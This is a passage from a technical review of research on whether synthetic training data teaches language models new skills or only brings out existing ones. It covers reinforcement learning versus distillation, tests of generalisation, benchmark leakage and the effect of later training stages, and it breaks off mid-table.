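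Training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own text raised its scores on science questions, commonsense questions, school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The largest arithmetic gain was brief and faded with further training. Training on ordinary text didn't improve arithmetic and made programming steadily worse, so extra training alone can't explain the gains. The pattern was similar when the test prompts included worked examples, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the test format.

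The researchers then trained the same small Qwen model on text from other models. Its own text worked best, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, helped less. Text from a Llama model with a billion parameters helped least and often did harm. The results also depended on which model was being trained. The Llama model didn't improve at maths when trained on its own text or on Qwen's, and it got worse at programming when trained on its own text.

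No simple measure of the text predicted this ranking. Passages produced almost the same gain whether or not they resembled the arithmetic test. Predictability did not explain the ranking either. The student's average prediction error per token was nearly the same on its own text (9.10) as on Llama's (9.01), yet only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the source and student must be compatible for training to strengthen abilities the student already has. They did not measure compatibility separately from the gains, so the idea does little yet to explain the ranking.

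The paper presents the Qwen results mainly as curves but gives clearer figures for Pythia, a family of models with public pretraining data. After training on its own text, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gained about 2.5 points on the science questions and 1.5 on the commonsense ones. The researchers also gave it the first 50 tokens of 40,000 pretraining passages and counted how many it could continue word for word. The number fell from about 540 to 34 for ordinary text and from 2,660 to 1,390 for code. (The abstract reports a fall of more than 95%, but this matches only the smaller Pythia's results on ordinary text.) Because the model recalled less of its pretraining text after this training, better recall can't explain the gains.

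These are small gains in small models, and the design could only detect elicitation, where training brings out an ability the model already has. It can't show what happens when a stronger teacher model writes the text.

### What distillation adds

The word-problem models trained from scratch showed that synthetic traces can add an ability. For pretrained models, much of the evidence comes from comparing distillation with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested models from several families on maths, programming and problems with images. This is how one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed as reinforcement learning went on, in percentages of problems solved:

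| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable, but it did not increase the range of problems the model could solve, and on the harder test, AIME 2024, that range shrank. Given repeated attempts, the trained model solved 19 AIME problems, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

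Kim and colleagues attribute this to how such training works. If all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, that problem contributes nothing to training. The adjustments to the model then come from easier problems, and they can make a rare solution to a hard problem even rarer.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. Kim and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems (21 of 30) at least once in 256 attempts. Its base model solved 56.7% (17 of 30) and did no better with 512 attempts. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few problems, but they found a similar pattern on MATH-500.

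Kim and colleagues then tested whether the student had learned new knowledge or only a better way of working. They trained another copy of the same base model on solutions by the teacher model QwQ-32B, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook it when both had many attempts at each problem. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 examples and theirs on at most 30,000, and the two datasets also differed in teacher and difficulty. The amount of data or the harder problems could explain the result just as well.

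Another of their experiments suggests that pass@k does not capture everything reinforcement learning changes. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on correct solutions from two sources. Training on its own solutions raised its MATH-500 score only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training on solutions from the version that had gone through reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, almost matching that version's own score. The solutions from the reinforcement learning version were not noticeably longer and contained fewer phrases like "let's verify". Reinforcement learning had therefore produced better training text without widening the range of problems the model could solve.

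### Skills the base model did not have

A base model may already solve most familiar maths problems within a few hundred attempts, which leaves little room for a new ability to appear. Researchers therefore need to either control pretraining as well or test a skill that is very unlikely to occur in it. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 invented functions that transform strings of letters and have meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbours, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts quotation marks around each letter.

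A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned the functions one at a time. It wrote solutions with the definitions in its prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model trained on pairs of functions, such as func_15 applied to the result of func_16. One arm used reinforcement learning, and another used rejection fine-tuning, a form of curated synthetic data in which the model imitates correct solutions to the same problems. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

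After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Neither rejection fine-tuning on pairs nor reinforcement learning on single functions improved results on chains of three by much. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems creates a "reranking illusion", because easy problems that the base model could already solve hide a new skill on the hard ones. The model already solved about 5% of chains of three before this training, so the skill was not completely absent. Their pass@k results are more convincing, because they show large gains on problems that the starting model almost never solved, even in many attempts.

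In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language and wrote 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles of one type. Before training on these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because the model produced none. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

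Reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base model shows in any practical number of attempts. Researchers still disagree about how much ability the model needs beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked only if the earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without those, the model gained nothing, although it could solve the individual problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports similar results for chains of four string functions. Models scored below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. They scored about 40% after fine-tuning on composed examples, and about 50% when reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.

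*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan's model could probably solve some pairs before reinforcement learning began, which gave it successes to learn from. In the other two experiments, a curated dataset had to supply the first examples of combining skills.

### Which claims need a new ability?

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether training added an ability or brought out an existing one. A company that wants correct answers on the first attempt benefits either way. Pass@k overstates what the base model offers such a company, because someone still has to recognise the correct attempt among hundreds. One practical substitute is to take the most common answer. When Kim and colleagues did this with 256 attempts by their 1.5-billion-parameter base model, it scored 72.0% on MATH-500. After reinforcement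 learning, the model scored 74.2% with one attempt, so even if training added no ability, it greatly reduced the number of attempts needed.

Other claims about a dataset do depend on novelty:

- **The data taught a skill that the model lacked.** The base model has to fail with worked examples and many attempts, preferably on a skill that researchers invented.
- **The data will help other models too.** If the data only brought out an existing ability, a base model without that ability may gain little, as the Llama results suggest.
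- **Removing the data will remove the ability.** This fails if the base model already had it.
- **A model can keep improving on text it writes itself.** If such text only brings out existing abilities, the gains will stop near the limit of what the base model can already solve in many attempts.

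## Does the skill work on problems unlike the synthetic ones?

Programs that write training problems usually work from a limited set of templates, and a model can learn the templates without learning much else. For example, a program might write, "Each crate holds 4 boxes and each box holds 6 pens. How many pens are in 3 crates?" The answer is 3 × 4 × 6 = 72. A model trained on a million such problems could learn to multiply any three numbers it finds. It would then solve every new problem from the same program but fail almost all others.

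Researchers can find this out with a ladder of tests, each less like the training problems than the one before:

| Test | Example | What a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers in the same template | "Each crate holds 7 boxes and each box holds 5 pens. How many pens are in 2 crates?" (70) | The model memorised the training answers |
| Longer problems | "Each lorry carries 5 pallets, each pallet holds 8 crates, each crate holds 4 boxes and each box holds 6 pens. How many pens are in 3 lorries?" (2,880) | It learned a routine with a fixed number of steps |
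| New wording | "Sam bought three crates of pens. Pens come six to a box, and a crate takes four boxes. How many pens did he buy?" (72) | It relies on the template's phrases |
| Problems written by people | "A school needs a pen for each of its 130 pupils. Pens come in crates of 4 boxes, with 6 pens in a box. How many crates should it order?" (6) | It relies on a habit of the generator, such as always requiring multiplication |
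| A different task that needs the same skill | "In which country was the director of this film born?", with one article that names the director and another that gives her birthplace | The skill works only in arithmetic |

The film question involves no arithmetic, but the solver still has to find one result and use it to find the next.

The trained model still needs a control at every step, because a pretrained model may already be able to solve the synthetic problems. A low score can have causes other than a missing skill, such as facts the model doesn't know. The order of difficulty also varies between models. New wording is hard for a model trained on only one template, but easy for one trained on the web. Longer problems can be much harder even when nothing else changes, as they were for the models trained on generated word problems.

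### From invented people to Wikipedia

Some synthetic training carries over to very different tasks. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on program-generated questions about fictional worlds. They then tested the models on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. Most of these questions were based on Wikipedia. The prompt contained the necessary paragraphs along with irrelevant ones, so the models had to find and combine facts but didn't need to remember them.

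The main experiments used four models from the Qwen and Phi families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and four training sets of 10,000 questions each. One set, PhantomWiki, describes worlds of 25 invented people in encyclopaedia-style articles. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The other sets contain arithmetic word problems, questions about how two members of a family are related, and puzzles about who is lying. All the models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final answer and no reasoning traces to imitate.

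Kabra and colleagues report gains on all five real tests. After training on PhantomWiki, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved its F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers, by 56% to 131%. These are relative gains from low scores, such as 0.14 on MuSiQue. Training on real multi-hop questions still worked better. One of the five tests used Wikipedia-based questions with altered facts, so better recall of Wikipedia can't fully explain the gains.

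Training on the arithmetic problems is a test of the top step of the ladder. The researchers tried it with reinforcement learning and with imitation of correct solutions that the generator had written. They also trained models with a reward only for putting an answer between the right markers, to measure the benefit of learning the format. HotpotQA is one of the Wikipedia tests:

| Model | Test | Before | Format reward | Imitation | Answer reward |
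|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Arithmetic (% correct) | 2.4 | – | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Arithmetic (% correct) | 13.5 | – | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The smaller model learned arithmetic better by imitation, but reinforcement learning helped it more with HotpotQA. Its score there rose by 0.12, and about 0.02 of that came from the format. For the larger model, the format reward alone produced 0.05 of the 0.07 gain. Each HotpotQA score has a standard error of about 0.02, so these shares are rough, but they don't support the paper's claim that all of Qwen3's improvement came from learning to combine facts. The format reward alone helped a Qwen2.5 model far more, raising its score from 0.02 to 0.43.

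The comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning covers only one kind of synthetic problem, with solutions in a rigid style. It shows that a model can master such solutions without getting much better at anything else, but training on solutions in a more natural style might help more with other problems.

To see whether the reasoning itself had improved, Kabra and colleagues used two tests that include the correct answer to each intermediate question, such as the director's name in the question about the film director. As training went on, more of the smallest model's traces contained the correct intermediate answers, although the reward had depended only on the final answer. A trace that repeats more names from the paragraphs would also score higher, so this is weaker evidence than a check of each step.

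The models also improved on synthetic questions with more steps than any in their training. Kabra and colleagues argue that because the worlds were fictional, the models can't have been using memorised knowledge and so must have learned to combine facts. But the models could have known how to combine facts before this training. The smallest model scored 0.36 on HotpotQA beforehand, so it could probably already link some facts. The training may have made an existing skill more reliable and less tied to the subject matter.

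### Changing one thing at a time

The strongest evidence against such transfer comes from a much simpler task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation, "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. To rotate and then shift LAMP, the model writes YNZC as its trace and NZCY as its answer.

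With two operations, there are four possible pairs. Zhao and colleagues left some of them out of training and tested the models on those. The table gives the share of responses in which both trace and answer were exactly right, and BLEU, the measure of overlap with the correct text:

| Training | Test | Exactly right (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs as in the test | Same pairs | 100.00 | 1.00 |
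| Three of the pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Only one operation, used twice | A pair with the other operation in it | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Only one operation, used twice | The other operation, used twice | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The second row is the most striking because only the combination of operations was new to the model. A model trained on every pair except "rotate, rotate" got the trace for that pair right every time, but the answer right only 0.01% of the time. Given LAMP, it would correctly write YNZC, then continue with a pair it knew, usually by shifting instead of rotating again. Another model, trained only on "rotate, shift", always gave the right answer to "shift, rotate" but never the right trace. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could rotate first, as it had in training, and still end at NZCY.

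Small changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters couldn't handle three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy, mostly when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations.

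Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "mirage" outside the range of the training data. They support this with a limit on the error:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected error on the test, and the first term on the right is the average error on *n* training examples. *B* is the largest possible error. *Δ* measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. When the test contains only types of problem absent from training, *Δ* is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. The formula therefore doesn't rule out any result, from total failure to complete success. The word-problem model trained on correct traces, for instance, still solved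 most problems that were somewhat longer than any in its training.

Zhao and colleagues trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion, and accuracy fell in much the same way across these sizes. This partly answers the objection that such experiments use tiny models.

Narrow training data is a better explanation than model size. When a model trains on only three combinations of two operations, it can memorise each pair as a routine, and nothing in training rewards it for treating the second operation separately. The biography experiments had a similar problem, which varying the wording and order largely solved. In this case, fine-tuning on a few examples of the missing combinations, about 15 in 100,000, was enough for the models to start handling them. Yuan and colleagues' model, which had 25 string functions to combine,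 extended its skill to longer chains after reinforcement learning, but barely did so after imitation.

The ladder measures how far a problem is from the synthetic data, which may be very different from how far it is from everything the model has trained on. A question about a film director seems unlike an arithmetic problem, but the pretraining data for Kabra and colleagues' models probably included thousands of questions like it. By contrast, a fifth letter is new to a model that has trained only on strings of four letters.

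### When the test problems are in the training data

A model can appear to solve problems unlike the synthetic ones because the test problems, or close copies, were in its training data. This can happen even with synthetic data, since the teacher model may have memorised a public test and reproduce parts of it when a developer asks for exercises.

Microsoft's phi-1, a model for writing Python code, is an early example of the difficulty. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained it on code selected from the web and synthetic textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned it on about 880,000 synthetic exercises. Phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, solved 29% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written by people, before fine-tuning and 50.6% after. StarCoder, an open model more than ten times the size, solved 41.5%.

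The researchers recognised that leakage could explain the score. They first searched for sequences of 13 words that occurred in both sets of problems, and found only four false alarms. A reworded copy would pass that search, so they also compared the meaning and structure of the solutions. They then removed the matching exercises, trained the model again and reported the results separately for test problems with and without a match. The table gives the percentage solved, for a strict and a loose definition of a match:

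| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1, matches removed | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: with a match | 71 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| Strict: without | 93 | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Loose: with a match | 116 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| Loose: without | 48 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |

Removing the exercises that matched under the strict definition left the total unchanged at 50.6%. Removing those that matched under the loose definition, 40% of the exercises, lowered it to 45.1%. The exercises had added 21.6 points, so this removed 5.5 of them, and some of that loss may have come from having less data. Close copies, at least the ones this search could find, therefore explain a minor part of the gain.

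The evidence that phi-1 outperforms StarCoder is weaker. Gunasekar and colleagues write that phi-1 still won by a large margin after the heaviest pruning, but its 45.1% and StarCoder's 41.5% differ by six problems, which could easily be chance. The two models did about equally well on problems without a match, and on 50 unusual problems written by a team that had no access to the exercises. On those 50, graded by GPT-4, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, a difference Gunasekar and colleagues call significant. These problems are better evidence that the exercises taught phi-1 something, because it scored 37% on them before training on the exercises.

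Microsoft withheld some details of how it had generated the data, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work to settle the question. Research on synthetic textbooks continues. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), for example, is about organising them at the level of whole books. Researchers now commonly combine several methods to check for leakage. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems by looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning.

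### Practice on the test's task

Each of phi-1's exercises was to write a Python function from its description, which is also the task in HumanEval. Even if no HumanEval problems leaked into the exercises, the model had far more practice at this task than its rivals. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, but *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) shows how much it can distort comparisons between models.

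They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining computation, and *r* is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise with computation at *c_e*, at a rate of *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

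Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. None came from the tests themselves. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and *θ* fell to half a point on both tests. The researchers also created the gap by giving the practice to only some of the older models, which then led the rest by 9 and 22 points. Giving all the models further practice removed the lead.

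Memorised test questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under the usual procedure, which checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same answers were listed as multiple-choice options, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. The questions had not changed, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

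Researchers can apply the same remedy to curated data by giving the trained model and its control identical practice on the test's task and measuring how much of the gain remains. For phi-1, this would mean fine-tuning StarCoder on the same exercises. But the practice can also hide a real benefit of the curated data. Working through 600,000 maths problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so if a curated dataset had already taught the trained model the same mathematics, the control would catch up during practice.

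### X-Coder on two versions of a test

Leakage and practice both make the results harder to interpret for X-Coder, a pair of programming models whose fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only synthetic problems, solutions and tests. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 problems with long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems. They tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of human-written programming contest problems released in successive versions. The model solved 62.9% of version 5 and 55.8% of the newer version 6, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

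This fall of 7.1 points might suggest that the skill weakens as problems become less familiar. But models trained on real contest problems fell by similar amounts when Wu and colleagues tested them under one procedure:

| Model | Training problems | Version 5 | Version 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder, 7B | Synthetic | 62.9 | 55.8 | −7.1 |
| X-Coder, 14B | Synthetic | 67.5 | 63.4 | −4.1 |
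| OlympicCoder, 7B | Real | 41.2 | 34.1 | −7.1 |
| OCR-Nemotron, 7B | Real | 49.6 | 44.2 | −5.4 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | Real | 46.5 | 40.5 | −6.0 |
| DeepCoder, 14B | Real | 56.5 | 47.2 | −9.3 |

The versions are also small, at 268 and 175 problems. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and eight attempts reduce it only somewhat. The score could therefore have fallen because one version happened to contain harder problems. The other models' results don't independently confirm that the fall is real, because harder problems would lower their scores too.

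If the drop is real, version 6 may be harder for models like these. The model that X-Coder started from rose from 17.5% to 21.7%, however. It can solve few problems other than easy ones, so a version with more easy problems and more very hard ones could produce both changes. Alternatively, the older problems may have leaked into the training of many models. Wu and colleagues found no close copies of either version in their synthetic problems, and no test problem shared more than 7% of its 13-token sequences with any of them. That check doesn't cover what the starting model and the teachers had learned from the web. In one failed attempt, X-Coder stopped reasoning and tried to recall someone's accepted contest solution and translate it into Python. The process of making the synthetic problems also began with a list of topics and techniques from 10,000 real code samples.

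The gain over the starting model is more informative than the fall. It was 45.4 points on version 5 and 34.1 on version 6, far too large for chance. Practice on the task could explain part of it, since the synthetic problems imitate the style of contest websites. In an ablation close to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on the same 200,000 problems with either short or long traces, so both students had the same amount of practice in number of problems. The student with short traces scored 43.1% on version 5 and 37.6% on version 6, and the one with long traces scored 60.3% and 53.5%. The traces came from different teachers, so length may not be the only cause, but familiarity with the task can't easily explain the gap of 16 or 17 points between the students. The student with long traces learned something by imitation that carried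 over to problems written by people.

The advantage of synthetic problems came from being able to generate more of them, not from each one being better than a real problem. With about the same amount of training text, a model trained on 25,000 synthetic problems with eight solutions each scored 52.5% on version 5, compared with 53.6% for one trained on 28,000 real problems with about 26 solutions each. Using 200,000 different synthetic problems with one solution each raised the score to 60.3%.

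X-Coder also improved on three other programming tests, but all three consist of short, self-contained problems. Wu and colleagues did not test X-Coder on tasks such as finding a bug in a large program, and they caution that their conclusions may not extend to such tasks.

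## Can the benefit stay hidden until later training?

Training data can change a model without changing its test scores, and the difference may appear only after the model trains on something else. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, for example, models could use facts much better if they had seen them in varied versions, but this became clear only after fine-tuning on questions.

An early advantage can also disappear, as the newer models' lead did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study once every model had the same practice.

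Developers seldom release a model right after the training stage that used synthetic data. Fine-tuning usually follows pretraining, and reinforcement learning often follows fine-tuning. A score measured before these later stages may poorly predict what the data contributes to the finished model.

### The same later training for every arm

To find out, researchers can train the arms on different data, test them, put all of them through one identical later stage and test them again. Suppose that arm *A* has the component under study, arm *B* lacks it, and *L* is the later stage. The delayed effect is the change in *A*'s lead:

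$$\text{delayed effect} = \big[S(A+L) - S(B+L)\big] - \big[S(A) - S(B)\big]$$

Here are three invented outcomes:

| | *A* before | *B* before | *A* after | *B* after | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden benefit | 40 | 40 | 65 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Vanishing benefit | 50 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
| Lasting benefit | 50 | 40 | 65 | 55 | 10 | 10 |

The delayed effect depends on four scores, so if their errors are independent and similar in size, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two arms. An easy test can also make a benefit seem to vanish, because both arms score near 100%. A benefit will also stay hidden if nothing in the later training stage favors using what the data taught.

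### Two models that learned differently from the same rewards

Reinforcement learning is a natural choice for the later stage because it strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used it to train two base models with 3 billion parameters each, one Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.2, for 250 steps. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

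Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already showed useful behaviors that the rewards could strengthen. They had another language model count four of these in the solutions: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

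Two models from different companies differ in much besides these habits, so the researchers then changed Llama's habits directly. They call this priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown games under instructions to use certain habits and avoid the others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 such solutions and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. In two control arms, the solutions had either an empty trace or one full of placeholder tokens, as long as the traces with all four habits. They also tried a more general method, in which Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web mathematics before the reinforcement learning:

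| Llama's training before reinforcement learning | Countdown score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder traces of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four habits | At least as high as Qwen's |
| Wrong solutions with the same habits | The same as with correct solutions |
| Web mathematics rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen's |
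| Web mathematics with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

After priming with all four habits, Llama's solutions contained all four, but counting them at that point doesn't show whether they help. In later training, where rewards depended almost entirely on the final answer, checking and backtracking became more common, while setting intermediate goals and working backwards became rarer. This suggests that checking and backtracking were more useful in Countdown, though a habit can also spread by appearing in successful solutions without contributing to them. Setting intermediate goals and working backwards each persisted when the priming data paired it with backtracking alone.

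The difference in final scores between the arms is better evidence of use. Placeholder traces gave Llama the same practice in writing long responses, but it improved little when later trained with rewards. However, every set of solutions with habits included backtracking, and the placeholder traces contained no working. The priming experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of seeing any worked attempts. The web mathematics partly fills this gap, because both versions contained worked mathematics in the same format and amount. But they came from different documents, so the habits may not have been the only difference.

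The result for wrong solutions is understandable because a failed attempt at Countdown can still demonstrate how to search well, if it calculates each combination correctly and rejects those that miss the target. Later training then rewarded attempts that succeeded. The earlier experiments with corrupted traces mostly tested students straight after fine-tuning, without a later stage to make up for wrong answers in the data.

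Counting phrases could also have given the wrong impression of Qwen. Early in training, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another without comment until it reached the target. It was still comparing results with the target, but a search for sentences that described checking would have found fewer of them.

### Problems just beyond the model's range

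Gandhi and colleagues could not control what their models had learned in pretraining, but Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could, because in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* they trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. In one problem, Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools. The solver has to add these to get 8, because another city's number of medical schools depends on that total. The generator can produce the same kind of problem about schools, zoo animals or film festivals, and it sets the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations.

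Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Their main measure was a strict form of pass@128. An attempt counted only if its final answer was right and a program found every necessary step in it, which nearly rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but never raised pass@128, which was already close to 100%. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 in both ranges, by as much as 42%. Rewards also rose when the training problems had 9 to 12 operations. They soon levelled off when the training problems came from the easiest range,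 which pretraining had already covered, or from the hardest, 17 to 20 operations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability only under two conditions. Pretraining must leave headroom, meaning problems that the model can't yet solve even in many attempts. And the training problems must lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The second condition follows from how their training method works. It compares six attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the others, so it learns nothing from a problem if all six get the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that the attempts include both successes and failures is

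$$1 - p^6 - (1-p)^6$$

This is 97% at *p* = 0.5, but only 6% at *p* = 0.99 or 0.01, and 0.6% at *p* = 0.001.

Both conditions help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested models on familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where the base models could already solve most problems if given many attempts. Yuan and colleagues used invented functions, which left more room for improvement. The edge of competence also depends on the reward. With partial credit, for instance, Sun and colleagues' model could start learning from puzzles it had never solved.

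### Pretraining data that later training made useful

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining data and kept the reinforcement learning identical, using problems with 11 to 14 operations. Pretraining with a larger share of problems with 8 to 10 operations improved results both before and after reinforcement learning. But the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when these problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, where it added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a 50% share, the model gained less but finished higher because it started higher. A developer who chose data by the size of the later gain would therefore have picked the 20% mixture, which produced a weaker final model.

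The clearest hidden benefit involved problems in an unfamiliar setting. During pretraining, models saw problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, split evenly between the two settings. They failed to learn harder school problems when the two-operation ones made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% they learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

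That 1% had little visible effect until the later training drew on it. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a model with the same 1% share and varied the mix of problems in reinforcement learning. The model barely improved in the second setting when at most 1% of the problems came from it, but its pass@128 there rose by more than 76 points when 10% did. The score must therefore have started below 24%.

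Zhang and colleagues advise developers to cover a wide range of basic skills in pretraining and use reinforcement learning to combine them. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, which is a lot of practice with two-operation problems. Harder examples may also help more than simple ones when the share is very small. When the school problems had the full range of difficulty, a share of 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if the reinforcement learning included no school problems.

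Developers can also add a stage of imitation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, often called mid-training. To compare the two fairly, Zhang and colleagues gave them the same total computation. Imitating a token takes about 6 units per parameter, and a token in reinforcement learning takes about 10, because the model also has to generate it and compare it with the output of a reference copy. The equivalent number of imitation tokens is

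$$T = \tfrac{10}{6}\,N\,r\,L$$

where *N* is the number of problems, *r* the number of attempts at each and *L* the length of the text. With 102,400 problems, six attempts and 2,048 tokens, *T* is about 2.1 billion.

Combining imitation and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using 20% of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% was better for those with 15 to 20. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, so extra later training made up for the missing imitation stage on that measure.

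### Reasoning data in pretraining

These models knew only one kind of problem. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested a similar question on a much larger scale. They pretrained four models of 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One used only web text, mathematics and code. In the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the text. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on the same data, the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples with long traces from teacher models:

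| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
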